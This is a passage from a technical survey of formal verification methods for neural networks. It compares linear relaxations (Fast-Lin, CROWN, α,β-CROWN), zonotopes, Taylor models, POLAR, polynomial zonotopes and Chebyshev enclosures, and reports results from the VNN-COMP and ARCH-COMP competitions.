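Both ReLU inputs lie in [−2, 2], so the two candidate lower lines enclose equal areas. CROWN's published rule breaks this tie by choosing slope 1, which gives [−2, 3], a worse result than Fast-Lin's. The better result, [0, 3], requires slope 0.

Parallel lines preserve more cancellation, so they can also be better when the areas are not tied. The expression ReLU(z) − 0.5z, which can occur in a network with a skip connection, equals |z|/2. For z in [−2, 2], parallel lines give the exact range, [0, 1], while a lower line with slope 0 or 1 gives [−1, 1].

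In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the flexible slope proved robustness against larger perturbations on average. On a digit network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the largest perturbation each method could verify, averaged over 100 images, was 0.00823 for Fast-Lin and 0.00997 for CROWN, an increase of 21 per cent. On a seven-layer network for colour photographs, the increase was 26 per cent. CROWN took about twice as long (3.57 seconds instead of 1.53 on the digit network) because it has to compute separate coefficients for the upper and lower bounds, which share one set when the lines are parallel.

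CROWN also handles S-shaped activation functions. If the input range contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it further right, while the lower line starts at the right end and is tangent further left. On a symmetric range such as [−2, 2], the lines are parallel, with slope 0.204 for the sigmoid. They are the edges of the Chebyshev parallelogram, which was rejected for DeepZ in favour of the min-range rule. On asymmetric ranges, the slopes generally differ.

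### Why Fast-Lin and zonotopes give the same bounds

Suppose that Fast-Lin and a zonotope verifier with the DeepZ rule use the same range [l, u] for every hidden neuron. Fast-Lin's lines for an unstable ReLU are a vertical distance of −λl apart, which equals 2μ in the notation of the DeepZ rule. Both methods therefore allow the ReLU output a to be

a = λz + μ + μe, with e anywhere in [−1, 1].

In the zonotope, e is the ReLU's noise symbol, and the upper and lower lines correspond to e = 1 and e = −1, respectively. Stable ReLUs fit the same formula with μ = 0 and λ equal to 1 or 0.

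Replacing every ReLU with this formula turns the network into a chain of affine maps. Multiplying it out gives

y = c + w · x + k₁μ₁(1 + e₁) + k₂μ₂(1 + e₂) + …

Here kⱼ is the total coefficient of the j-th ReLU output in the expression for y. It equals the sum, over all paths from that ReLU to y, of the product of the weights and slopes along each path.

The zonotope verifier multiplies out from the inputs forward and then lets each eⱼ take its worst value. For the upper bound, the j-th term contributes

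kⱼμⱼ + |kⱼ|μⱼ.

Fast-Lin substitutes backward from the output. When it reaches the j-th ReLU, the coefficient there is kⱼ regardless of which lines it used in later layers, because both lines of each ReLU have the same slope. For the upper bound, it takes the upper line if kⱼ is positive, which contributes 2kⱼμⱼ, and the lower line if kⱼ is negative, which contributes 0. Both contributions equal kⱼμⱼ + |kⱼ|μⱼ. The term w · x is the same for both methods, so the upper bounds agree. The lower bounds agree by the same argument with the lines swapped.

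The assumption of equal intermediate bounds holds if neither verifier tightens them by other means. Both methods compute exact ranges in the first hidden layer. If the ranges agree up to some layer, the proof shows that they also agree for each neuron of the next layer.

For the output v above, the zonotope is

0.625 + 0.75ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.125ε₃ + 0.625ε₄ + 0.375ε₅ − 0.5ε₆,

with the range [−2.25, 3.5]. Fast-Lin's upper bound is 2.25 + 0.75x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is at most 3.5, and its lower bound is −1 + 0.75x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is at least −2.25.

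The proof does not extend to CROWN or DeepPoly. If a later ReLU's upper and lower bounding lines have different slopes, an earlier ReLU's coefficient in back-substitution depends on which line is used for the later one, so no single kⱼ exists.

Apart from rounding, this equivalence explains why Singh and colleagues found the two verifiers equally precise, but not why DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast.

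### Noise symbols or outputs

Affine forms give each approximation error its own noise symbol and keep it until the end of the computation. Because the final forms describe all outputs jointly, a verifier can bound any combination of them without another pass through the network. Back-substitution instead replaces each ReLU, as soon as it reaches it, with the bounding line that gives the worst case for the output being bounded. The resulting bound is valid only for that output, so bounding another combination of scores requires another pass.

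The two methods also differ in what determines their cost. In a network with n inputs and p neurons in each hidden layer, bounding the k-th layer by back-substitution with parallel lines takes about

p²(n + (k − 2)p)

multiplications, because every neuron in the layer needs its own pass. A zonotope takes about p²(n + (k − 2)s), where s is the number of unstable ReLUs per layer. The counts agree if every ReLU is unstable, and the zonotope needs less work if many are stable. This may account for part of DeepZ's advantage in speed, although the programming of the two verifiers probably matters as well.

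The comparison reverses if the verifier already has the intermediate bounds. To check the label of a 784-pixel image against nine alternatives, back-substitution carries nine rows of coefficients through the network. A zonotope verifier carries at least 784 columns, one for each pixel, and adds more at each unstable ReLU. Back-substitution therefore suits a search that splits a problem into many cases, because intermediate bounds computed before a split remain valid after it.

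### The triangle and the single-neuron limit

The triangle that the verifier Planet used is the smallest convex set containing the graph of an unstable ReLU. It is bounded above by the line λ(z − l) and below by the lines 0 and z. Back-substitution can use only one lower line at a time, so bounding an output with the whole triangle requires a linear program over every neuron in the network.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this linear program limits how tight the bounds from a large class of verifiers can be. If a method encloses each ReLU separately in a convex set that depends only on its input range, that set must contain the triangle, so the method's bounds can be no tighter than the linear program's, provided the program also computes the intermediate bounds optimally. Salman and colleagues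 also proved that solving the dual problem cannot give tighter bounds, and extended the result to other activation functions, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent.

The limit applies to affine arithmetic when it approximates each ReLU separately. The parallelogram contains the triangle whatever slope is used, and so does the rectangle of interval arithmetic. Intersecting the affine and interval ranges after every operation, as INTLAB does, therefore cannot avoid the limit.

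The small network y shows this limit. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLU inputs equal 1, so y is 2. The triangle allows each ReLU output to be as large as 1.5 there, so the linear program still returns an upper bound of 3.

Salman and colleagues used a cluster of 1,000 computers to solve the linear programs for every neuron and find out how much the limit matters in practice. The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time. The next table gives results for digit-classification networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The percentages are bounds on the share of test images that a network misclassifies either as they are or after a permitted perturbation. The last column comes from Wong and Kolter's algorithm, whose layer bounds are the same as Fast-Lin's and therefore the same as a zonotope's.

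| Training | ε | Attack (lower bound) | Exact solver | Triangle (upper bound) | Parallel lines (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For verification | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| For verification | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

Where the exact solver ran out of time on some images, its result is given as a range. On the first two networks, the triangle relaxation's bound on the error is about nine percentage points lower than the bound from parallel lines, but still far above the true error. On networks trained to be easy to verify, both bounds are much closer to the true error. Salman and colleagues also estimated the smallest perturbation that changes a label, using ten images from each data set. For digit networks trained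 normally or on attacked images, the attacks needed perturbations 1.5 to 5 times as large as those for which the linear programs could prove robustness.

Weng and colleagues' results likewise suggest that most of the loss comes from relaxing neurons separately. On a digit network with two layers of 20 neurons, Fast-Lin proved robustness up to 0.0309 on average and the most precise linear program reached 0.0319, while the exact value was 0.0777. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an approximation within a factor of about ln n for networks of n neurons. This proof covers perturbations measured by the sum of the changes to all inputs, rather than by the separate limit on each pixel used above.

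*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), however, passes this limit while still treating one neuron at a time. It encloses each neuron as a function of all its separate inputs, whereas the triangle uses only their weighted sum z. In the small network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂ on the input box, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is exact. In the paper's experiments, a fast propagation method using such inequalities surpassed the best possible result with triangles.

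### Optimised slopes in α-CROWN

CROWN chooses the lower slope of each ReLU to minimize the area of the relaxation, without regard to the output. α-CROWN instead treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound lower line, so the verifier can vary them within this range and keep the best bound it finds.

A common slope a gives a lower bound of −2a on y. Starting at a = 1, where the bound is −2, gradient ascent reduces a to 0, which raises the bound to 0. For ReLU(z) − 0.5z, the same procedure leads to a = 0.5, the slope of parallel lines. The best slope therefore depends on how the rest of the network uses the ReLU, whereas the Chebyshev and min-range rules depend only on the function and its input range.

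α-CROWN adjusts the slopes for the intermediate bounds together with those for the final output, as the tool's developers explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). It still cannot pass Salman and colleagues' limit, because each lower line it uses lies on or below the triangle.

### Split constraints in β-CROWN

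Branch and bound gets past the limit by picking an unstable ReLU and treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases, so that the ReLU is stable in each. Splitting every unstable ReLU would give an exact answer, but the number of cases can grow exponentially, as in AI2 without joins. The verifier therefore needs good bounds to settle most cases early.

Ordinary back-substitution ignores part of the information from a split. Suppose the verifier splits both ReLUs of the small network and considers the case where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Then y = 2x₁, which ranges from −2 to 2 over the whole input box, although the two conditions imply x₁ ≥ 0 and therefore y ≥ 0.

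β-CROWN includes the conditions in the bound by giving each one a multiplier. For any β₁ and β₂ that are not negative, this case satisfies

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂),

because the subtracted terms cannot be negative. With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the right-hand side is 0, so the lower bound rises from −2 to 0. The verifier adjusts the multipliers by gradient steps, like the slopes, and needs no linear-programming solver for this step. For this network, the four cases together give the exact range, [0, 2].

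The verifier α,β-CROWN combines both methods with cutting planes (extra linear inequalities that tighten the relaxation) and runs on graphics processors. For some small networks, it also uses mixed-integer programming. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the verifier's developers describe another addition that uses linear bounds to discard parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. This addition reduced the total running time on one family of control problems by more than half.

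### The verifier competition

Since 2020, the annual VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on shared problems and cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the results so that the best tool on each set of problems receives 100 points.

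The table lists the overall rankings for 2025 and the main-track results for 2026. That track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Main approach | Place 2025 | Place 2026 | Score 2026 | Properties proved 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear relaxation with splitting | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | several, including linear relaxation and zonotopes | – | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 |
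| PyRAT | zonotopes with splitting | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | logical search with bounds from relaxations | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 |
| CORA | zonotopes with splitting | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 | 878 |
| SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting | – | 9 | 665.3 | 544 |

Linear relaxation with branch and bound has thus stayed ahead, as Ladner and colleagues also conclude for both years. Zonotope tools remain competitive, although the best proved about 400 fewer properties than α,β-CROWN. PyRAT comes from CEA, where Goubault and Putot developed their zonotope analysis. In 2026, its developers found zonotopes useful for a new type of problem, in which a property relates several inputs or networks.

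The ranking depends on more than the relaxations. CORA placed sixth partly because the organisers counted it in only 13 sets of problems, compared with 24 for PyRAT. It averaged about 81 points per set, while PyRAT averaged 76 and α,β-CROWN 98. NeuralSAT proved more properties than PyRAT, but the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for it and none for PyRAT. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came close to the winner by combining most of the known techniques.

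SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a deliberately simple baseline, gives a rough idea of what the relaxations achieve without splitting. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. It proved just over a quarter as many properties as α,β-CROWN, but this difference somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and lacked the other refinements.

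Even α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, leaves some problems unsolved on networks trained to be verifiable. Kaulen ran it on six such image classifiers, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image, and it reached no answer in 2,994 of 60,000 cases. On the hardest network, it reached no answer in 14 per cent of cases.

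## Higher-order enclosures for networks and control loops

Zonotopes and linear relaxations enclose an activation function between straight lines. Taylor models also keep higher powers, which helps most when the function is smooth. The gain is small for a ReLU because no polynomial fits its kink well. Polynomials are more useful when a network controls a physical system, where errors accumulate over many steps and there are few variables.

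### The error at the kink

For a smooth function on a range of half-width w, the Chebyshev line has an error of at most Mw²/4, where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. Halving the range divides this bound by four. For a ReLU on [−w, w], the DeepZ formula gives an error of w/4, so halving the range only halves the error. On [−1, 1], the best line has a maximum error of 0.279 for eˣ and 0.25 for ReLU. On [−0.1, 0.1], the maximum error is 0.0025 for eˣ and 0.025 for ReLU.

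A higher degree changes only the constant factor in the error, which is w/16 for the best quadratic on [−w, w]. Taylor expansion does not improve even that constant. The ReLU has no derivative at 0, and its Taylor polynomial of order one or higher at any positive point is z, because all higher derivatives are zero. On [−1, 3], expanding at the midpoint gives an error of 1 at the left end, while the Chebyshev line's error is 0.375.

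### Splitting the input box

Splitting the inputs works better for ReLU networks than the slow decrease at the kink suggests, because most neurons become stable in most of the smaller boxes. The network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] has the true range [0, 2]. The table shows the bounds from the DeepZ rule when a verifier cuts the square into equal boxes and takes the union of the results.

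| Boxes | Boxes with an unstable ReLU | Enclosure of y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | [−1, 3] |
| 4 | 4 | [−0.5, 2.5] |
| 16 | 8 | [−0.25, 2.25] |
| 64 | 16 | [−0.125, 2.125] |

The excess at each end only halves from row to row, but with 64 boxes the bounds are exact in 48 of them. A ReLU in the first layer is unstable only in boxes that cross the line where its input is zero (a hyperplane if there are more than two inputs). If a verifier cuts each side into k parts, the share of such boxes falls roughly as 1/k, and so does the error in each. The average error therefore falls as 1/k², as it does for a smooth function, while the worst error falls as 1/k.

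A verifier can stop splitting a box once its bound proves the property, so it does most of its work near the kinks. Splitting the inputs always leaves some unstable boxes, but splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input, as β-CROWN does, cuts exactly along the kink. In deeper layers, the computed input ranges are too wide, so the verifier can still treat a neuron as unstable after it has become stable.

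### Networks in control loops

In a neural network control system, the network reads the state of a machine, called the plant, at fixed times and computes a control input, which stays constant until the next reading. Between readings, the plant follows a differential equation. Verification means determining whether any trajectory from a box of starting states can reach an unsafe state within a given time.

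Bounding the network's output with one tool and passing the resulting interval to a solver for the plant brings back the dependency problem at every control step. Suppose the plant moves from x to x + 0.5u and the controller sets u = −x. The true state halves at each step. But for x in [−1, 1], the controller's output range is also [−1, 1], and interval arithmetic puts the next state in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the computed bound is about ±58, while the true bound is about ±0.001.

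An affine form fixes the problem in this example because x and u share a symbol, so the next state is 0.5ε₁. If the plant is nonlinear, however, an affine form loses the curvature at every step, and the resulting error enters the next step as a new independent uncertainty. Solvers for differential equations had long used Taylor models for this reason. The number of variables is also manageable, since a polynomial of degree four in the twelve state variables of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, has at most 1,820 coefficients.

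*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) divides the tools for such systems into two groups. The first group bounds the range of the reachable states. The second encloses the function that takes each starting state to the state it reaches, so it keeps track of the dependence on the starting state from one control step to the next. This second approach handles large starting sets and long time spans better but often needs more computation.

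### POLAR

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) encloses the network's function by passing Taylor models through it layer by layer. Each layer takes one Taylor model per neuron of the previous layer, with the initial state as its variables. The layer's affine map combines these models exactly, apart from their remainders. POLAR then finds an interval [a, b] containing each neuron's input, approximates the activation function by a polynomial on that interval, bounds the approximation error, and substitutes the input's Taylor model into the polynomial.

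For a smooth activation function, the polynomial can be the Taylor expansion at the centre of the range, with a remainder from an interval bound on the next derivative. Where this is impossible or inaccurate, POLAR uses a Bernstein polynomial, which needs only the function's values at k + 1 equally spaced points. With t = (z − a)/(b − a), the Bernstein polynomial of degree k is

p(z) = Σ σ(a + s(b − a)/k) · C(k, s) · tˢ(1 − t)ᵏ⁻ˢ,

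where s runs from 0 to k and C(k, s) is the binomial coefficient. To bound its error, POLAR compares p with σ at the centres of m equal pieces of [a, b] and adds L(b − a)/m to the largest difference. The constant L limits how fast σ can change, so this margin covers the points between the samples.

ReLU allows an exact error bound. A convex function never rises above its Bernstein polynomial, so p is at least ReLU everywhere. The slope of p lies between 0 and 1, which means that the gap p − ReLU grows up to the kink and shrinks after it. Its largest value is p(0), and the enclosure is

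ReLU(z) in p(z) − p(0)/2 + [−p(0)/2, p(0)/2].

At degree one, p is the chord and this is the DeepZ rule. The next table compares the error p(0)/2 on [−w, w] for higher degrees with the smallest error possible for any polynomial of the same degree.

| Degree | Bernstein polynomial | Best polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25w | 0.25w |
| 2 | 0.125w | 0.0625w |
| 4 | 0.094w | 0.034w |
| 10 | 0.062w | 0.014w |

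For the two-ReLU network y on the full square, the degree-two rule gives

y in x₁ + 0.25x₁² + 0.25x₂² + [0, 1],

with the range [−0.75, 2.5] if the program bounds the polynomial exactly. The linear rule gives [−1, 3]. The best quadratic would give [−0.5, 2.5], the same as splitting the square into four boxes under the linear rule.

POLAR computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein enclosure where it can, and keeps the one with the smaller remainder after insertion. Comparing the errors before insertion is not enough. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the more accurate polynomial ends up with the wider remainder because its larger coefficients magnify the remainder of its input.

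POLAR stores each remainder with the product of the matrices that have since acted on it, and computes an interval only at the end. Enclosing the remainders in a box after each layer would cause wrapping in them also. For the linear part of the computation, storing the products has the same effect as noise symbols in affine arithmetic. The time for this bookkeeping grows with the square of the number of layers.

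### Verisig 2.0 and the measured gains

The first version of *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and Alur, 2018) used the fact that the sigmoid solves a quadratic differential equation, σ′ = σ(1 − σ), to rewrite the network as a dynamical system instead of approximating the activation functions directly. An existing solver could then analyze the network and plant together. Huang and colleagues report that the method did not scale beyond very small systems.

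*Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues) instead propagates Taylor models through sigmoid and tanh layers, and controls the remainder with preconditioning and shrink wrapping. It expands each activation function in a Taylor series, so it cannot handle ReLU.

POLAR verified all 28 test cases in its developers' comparison. The table gives single-core running times in seconds for some networks that both tools accept.

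| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Activation | POLAR | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 3 | 2 | 2 × 20 | sigmoid | 37 | 64 |
| Benchmark 5 | 3 | 3 × 100 | sigmoid | 25 | 280 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3 × 20 | tanh | 312 | 5,045 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | sigmoid | 194 | unproved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | sigmoid | 1,271 | unproved |

On the quadrotor, POLAR completed all 50 control steps, while Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for the first three and its remainders reached 10¹⁵ at the fourth.

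Huang and colleagues also switched POLAR's additions off one at a time on the quadrotor. With starting values uncertain by 0.1 and polynomials of degree three, storing the remainders with their matrices reduced the final remainder for the altitude from 0.0018 to 0.00022. Bernstein polynomials alone reduced it only to 0.0017. The Bernstein polynomials mattered more for wide starting sets. At an uncertainty of 0.4, only the version with both additions and degree four finished, although it used Bernstein polynomials for just 3 per cent of the neurons.

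At an uncertainty of 0.2, degree two failed in every configuration, while degrees three and four succeeded in all of them. This is direct evidence that higher-order terms help in a control loop, at least with a sigmoid controller. The tests did not include degree one, so they do not measure the full gain over linear forms.

POLAR-Express adds parallel computation and a more precise rule for ReLU. Wang and colleagues compared it with six other tools and reported that it was the most efficient and gave the tightest reachable sets.

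### Joining Taylor models to zonotopes

A program can also use the established method for each part of the loop, with zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. The difficulty is converting between them. For example, the Taylor model x + 0.1x² on [−1, 1] becomes the affine form 0.05 + ε₁ + 0.05ε₂. The new symbol ε₂ is unrelated to x, so the conversion loses the quadratic part's dependence on x, and that part can no longer cancel against anything. Schilling and colleagues, in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, point out that such losses occur in every control cycle and soon make the result useless.

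Their algorithm leaves the two existing methods unchanged. At the interface between them, it restricts the zonotopes to a structure that converts soundly to a Taylor model and back. It was the first to analyse all the problems of an annual competition for neural network control systems. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) avoids the break at this interface by describing the network and the plant in shared symbols. Its polynotopes extend this from linear to polynomial expressions.

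### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope is the image of a cube under a polynomial map. It has a centre c, dependent generators g₁, …, gₕ with a table of exponents E, and independent generators k₁, …, k_q. Its points are

c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · … · αₚ^Eₚᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼkⱼ,

with every α and β between −1 and 1. The exponents are whole numbers. If there are no dependent generators, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

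The polynomial zonotope with centre 0, generator (1, 0) for α and generator (0, 1) for α² is the parabola of all points (α, α²) with α from −1 to 1. The smallest box around it is [−1, 1] × [0, 1]. Zonotopes are convex, so every zonotope that contains the parabola also contains points far from it. Sums, products and polynomial functions of polynomial zonotopes are also polynomial zonotopes, so a program can compute them without approximation until it reduces the number of terms.

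A list of Taylor models with shared variables becomes a polynomial zonotope once the variables are rescaled to [−1, 1]. The polynomials give the centre and the dependent generators, and the remainder box gives independent generators along the axes. Converting back may not give an enclosure of a function. Wang and colleagues note that the variables of a polynomial zonotope need not be those of the starting state, so it encloses a set but not necessarily a function. The same is true of a zonotope considered apart from the affine forms that define it.

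*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) applies polynomial zonotopes to networks alone and to control loops. CORA, which also competes in VNN-COMP, uses this method for its control problems.

### Results from the 2026 competition

The ARCH workshop compares tools for control loops with neural networks every year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 12 problems, all run on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach combines linear relaxation for the network with Taylor models for the plant, and JuliaReach uses the method of Schilling and colleagues. A fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously, so it solves slightly different problems.

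The table gives times in seconds for proofs. The brackets show into how many boxes a tool divided the starting states.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, sigmoid network | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| TORA, ReLU network | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 66 (240) |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unproved | 67 (225) | 825 (72) |
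| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | unproved |
| Navigation, standard network | 412 (recursive splitting) | 135 (640) | unproved |
| Navigation, robust network | 2.3 | 22 (25) | 7.6 |

TORA is a control problem in which a rotating weight must steady a cart on a spring. JuliaReach had to split the starting box into 240 smaller boxes for the ReLU controller, but needed no splitting for the sigmoid controller. ReLU's kink at zero may be partly responsible, but the ReLU problem also has a wider starting box and lasts four times as long.

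The advantage of polynomial zonotopes is clearest on the quadrotor benchmark. CORA verified it in about half a minute, CROWN-Reach took almost an hour, and JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting box one hundredth as wide. On the double pendulum, however, CORA reached no answer, while the other two did. The tools differ in their plant solvers, splitting and programming languages as well as in their enclosures, so the times do not isolate the effect of polynomials. For example, rewriting its Taylor model software made JuliaReach up to 3.5 times as fast within a year.

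No tool verified the spacecraft docking problem, whose safety condition is nonlinear. The networks in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons, far fewer than the networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation. POLAR and Verisig did not take part in 2026, so it is unclear how they compare with current tools.

### Why Taylor enclosures fail on wide ranges

The tools above mostly use Taylor expansion for smooth functions. Xie and Alanwar (2026) show in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that this limits how wide a range the tools can handle, and that a different polynomial of the same degree removes the limit.

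The first example is the Runge function, 1/(1 + 25x²), on [−1, 1]. It is smooth for every real x but has singularities at the complex points x = ±0.2i, where the denominator is zero. A Taylor series at a point m converges only inside the circle around m that reaches the nearest singularity, even if x stays real. At the midpoint, m = 0, the circle's radius is 0.2, a fifth of the distance to either end of the interval.

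The Taylor polynomial of degree ten at 0 is 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − … − 25⁵x¹⁰. At x = 1 it equals about −9.4 million, while the function equals 1/26. A sound enclosure needs a remainder of about the same size, so it is about 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the true range. Raising the degree by two multiplies the error by about 25. The difficulty in Neumaier's example 1/(1 + x + 100x²) has the same cause, since its singularities lie exactly 0.1 from 0 and the range of x ends at that distance.

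Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor polynomial with one that equals the function at N + 1 points spread over the whole input interval. On [−1, 1], these Chebyshev points are cos((2j + 1)π/(2N + 2)) for j from 0 to N. For the Runge function at degree ten, the enclosure is only 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

The Chebyshev polynomial converges if the function has no singularity inside some ellipse whose foci are the two ends of the range. Such an ellipse can be as thin as necessary, so a singularity off the real line never prevents convergence. For a singularity at height d above the midpoint of a range of half-width w, the error falls roughly as ρ⁻ᴺ, with

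ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

This is above 1 for every w, and it is 1.22 for the Runge function. The Taylor error changes roughly as (w/d)ᴺ, so it grows with N whenever w exceeds d.

Their main theorem derives limits on certified width from these rates. For a required accuracy τ and a high degree N, the largest half-width a Taylor enclosure can handle is about d · τ^(1/N), which never exceeds d. The Chebyshev enclosure can handle any width, but the degree it needs grows about linearly with w/d. The theorem assumes that the nearest singularities are a pair of simple poles, as they are for the sigmoid, tanh and 1/(1 + x²).

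The sigmoid has its nearest singularities at ±πi. The next table gives the largest error on [−4, 4] for three polynomials of the same degree.

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

POLAR's Bernstein polynomials converge, but slowly. A steeper sigmoid, σ(x/s) with s below 1, has its nearest singularities at ±πsi, which reduces the width a Taylor enclosure can cover. The limit is strictest for ranges centred at 0, where the sigmoid switches between its two levels and where a controller that uses it to blend two modes switches between them.

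For a sound enclosure, Xie and Alanwar compute several error bounds and keep the smallest. One of them is

M wᴺ⁺¹ / ((N + 1)! 2ᴺ),

where M bounds the derivative of order N + 1. It is smaller than the corresponding Taylor bound by a factor of 2ᴺ, and for N = 1 it is the Mw²/4 of the Chebyshev line. They cite affine arithmetic as a linear precedent for their choice of polynomial.

### Closed-loop and image tests

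To isolate the effect, Xie and Alanwar ran the same polynomial zonotope program with Taylor and with Chebyshev polynomials of degree four. The table gives the ratio between the widest starting sets that the two versions could propagate to the end.

| System | Nonlinear function | Chebyshev/Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| TORA with network controllers | sigmoid, tanh | 1.25–1.67 |
| Oscillator with rational damping | 1/(1 + x²) | 1.11–1.22 |
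| Oscillator with a sigmoid gate | σ(x/s) | 1.09–1.16 |
| Pendulum | sine | 1.07–1.16 |
| Cruise control | tanh | 1.05 |
| Planetary orbit | x^(−3/2) | 1.02 |
| Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators | polynomials only | 1.000 |

These gains are far below the factor of 2⁴ = 16 in the error bound for a single function. Both versions put part of the state into a box after every step, and the wrapping error from that box soon dominates. The experiment first gave ratios of 1.33 to 1.38, which fell to between 1.09 and 1.22 when Xie and Alanwar improved the remainders of the Taylor version.

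A small difference in enclosure width can determine whether a proof succeeds. For one starting set on the damped oscillator, the Taylor enclosure diverged at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev enclosure proved that the system stays within its limits and reaches its goal. With the sigmoid gate, the Taylor enclosure diverged at step 21, and the Chebyshev enclosure again completed the proof. Splitting the starting set also allows the Taylor version to succeed, but this took 1.4 to 3 times as many runs in the cases tested.

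On the published starting sets of the ARCH problems, the two versions agreed to eight digits. For TORA with sigmoid units, they differed only on much wider starting boxes. The Taylor version failed at about 76 times the published width, with either of the two polynomial degrees used, and the Chebyshev version failed at about 102 times. The guarantees apply only to a step-by-step numerical approximation of each system. Covering the continuous motion would also require a bound on the approximation error.

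The image experiments used a tanh network with six hidden layers of 200 neurons that classifies 97.1 per cent of MNIST test digits correctly. They allowed a brightness shift of up to 0.30 and a contrast change of up to 30 per cent, each applied equally to all pixels. This requires two variables, whereas changing every pixel independently would require 784.

Over 60 digits, the Chebyshev version certified a share of the permitted changes that was on average 1.12 times the Taylor version's. When only contrast varied, the Chebyshev version certified the full range for 58 digits, the Taylor version for 52, and interval arithmetic for none. So most of the gain over intervals comes from carrying the dependence through six layers, and less comes from the choice of polynomial.

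### Where the choice of polynomial makes no difference

If the system contains only polynomials, polynomial zonotopes represent each step exactly before any reduction, and the program never has to approximate a function. In 280 paired runs on the Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators, the two versions gave identical results to the last bit.

Functions such as the sine and the exponential have no finite singularities, so their Taylor series converge on every range. For these functions, Chebyshev polynomials allow a range at most about twice as wide. When the singularity lies on the real line, as in the orbit problem, it always stays outside the range and neither method has a fixed limit. The Chebyshev advantage appears only at high degrees.

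ReLU networks gain nothing from the Chebyshev version either. It tied with the other version on a ReLU controller from the ARCH problems and was slightly worse on isolated ReLU layers. Smooth networks gain little when perturbations are small, because each neuron's input then stays in a range where both polynomials are accurate.

### Automatic bounds on Taylor remainders

The remainder can be improved without changing the polynomial. Streeter and Dillon (2022), in *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series*, introduced AutoBound, which encloses a function around x₀ by

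f(x) in P(x) + I · (x − x₀)ᵏ,

where P is the Taylor polynomial of degree k − 1 and I is an interval. A Taylor model adds the same remainder interval everywhere. AutoBound multiplies its interval by a power of the distance from x₀, so the enclosure narrows towards that point. Replacing (x − x₀)ᵏ by its range turns the result into an ordinary Taylor model of order k − 1.

The classical way to find I is to derive a formula for the k-th derivative, evaluate it with interval arithmetic and divide by k!. AutoBound instead carries a polynomial with an interval coefficient through each operation of the original function. *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (2023) describes this as an interval version of Taylor-mode automatic differentiation, a standard technique for computing derivatives of a program. Like Taylor model arithmetic, AutoBound computes the polynomial and its error together.

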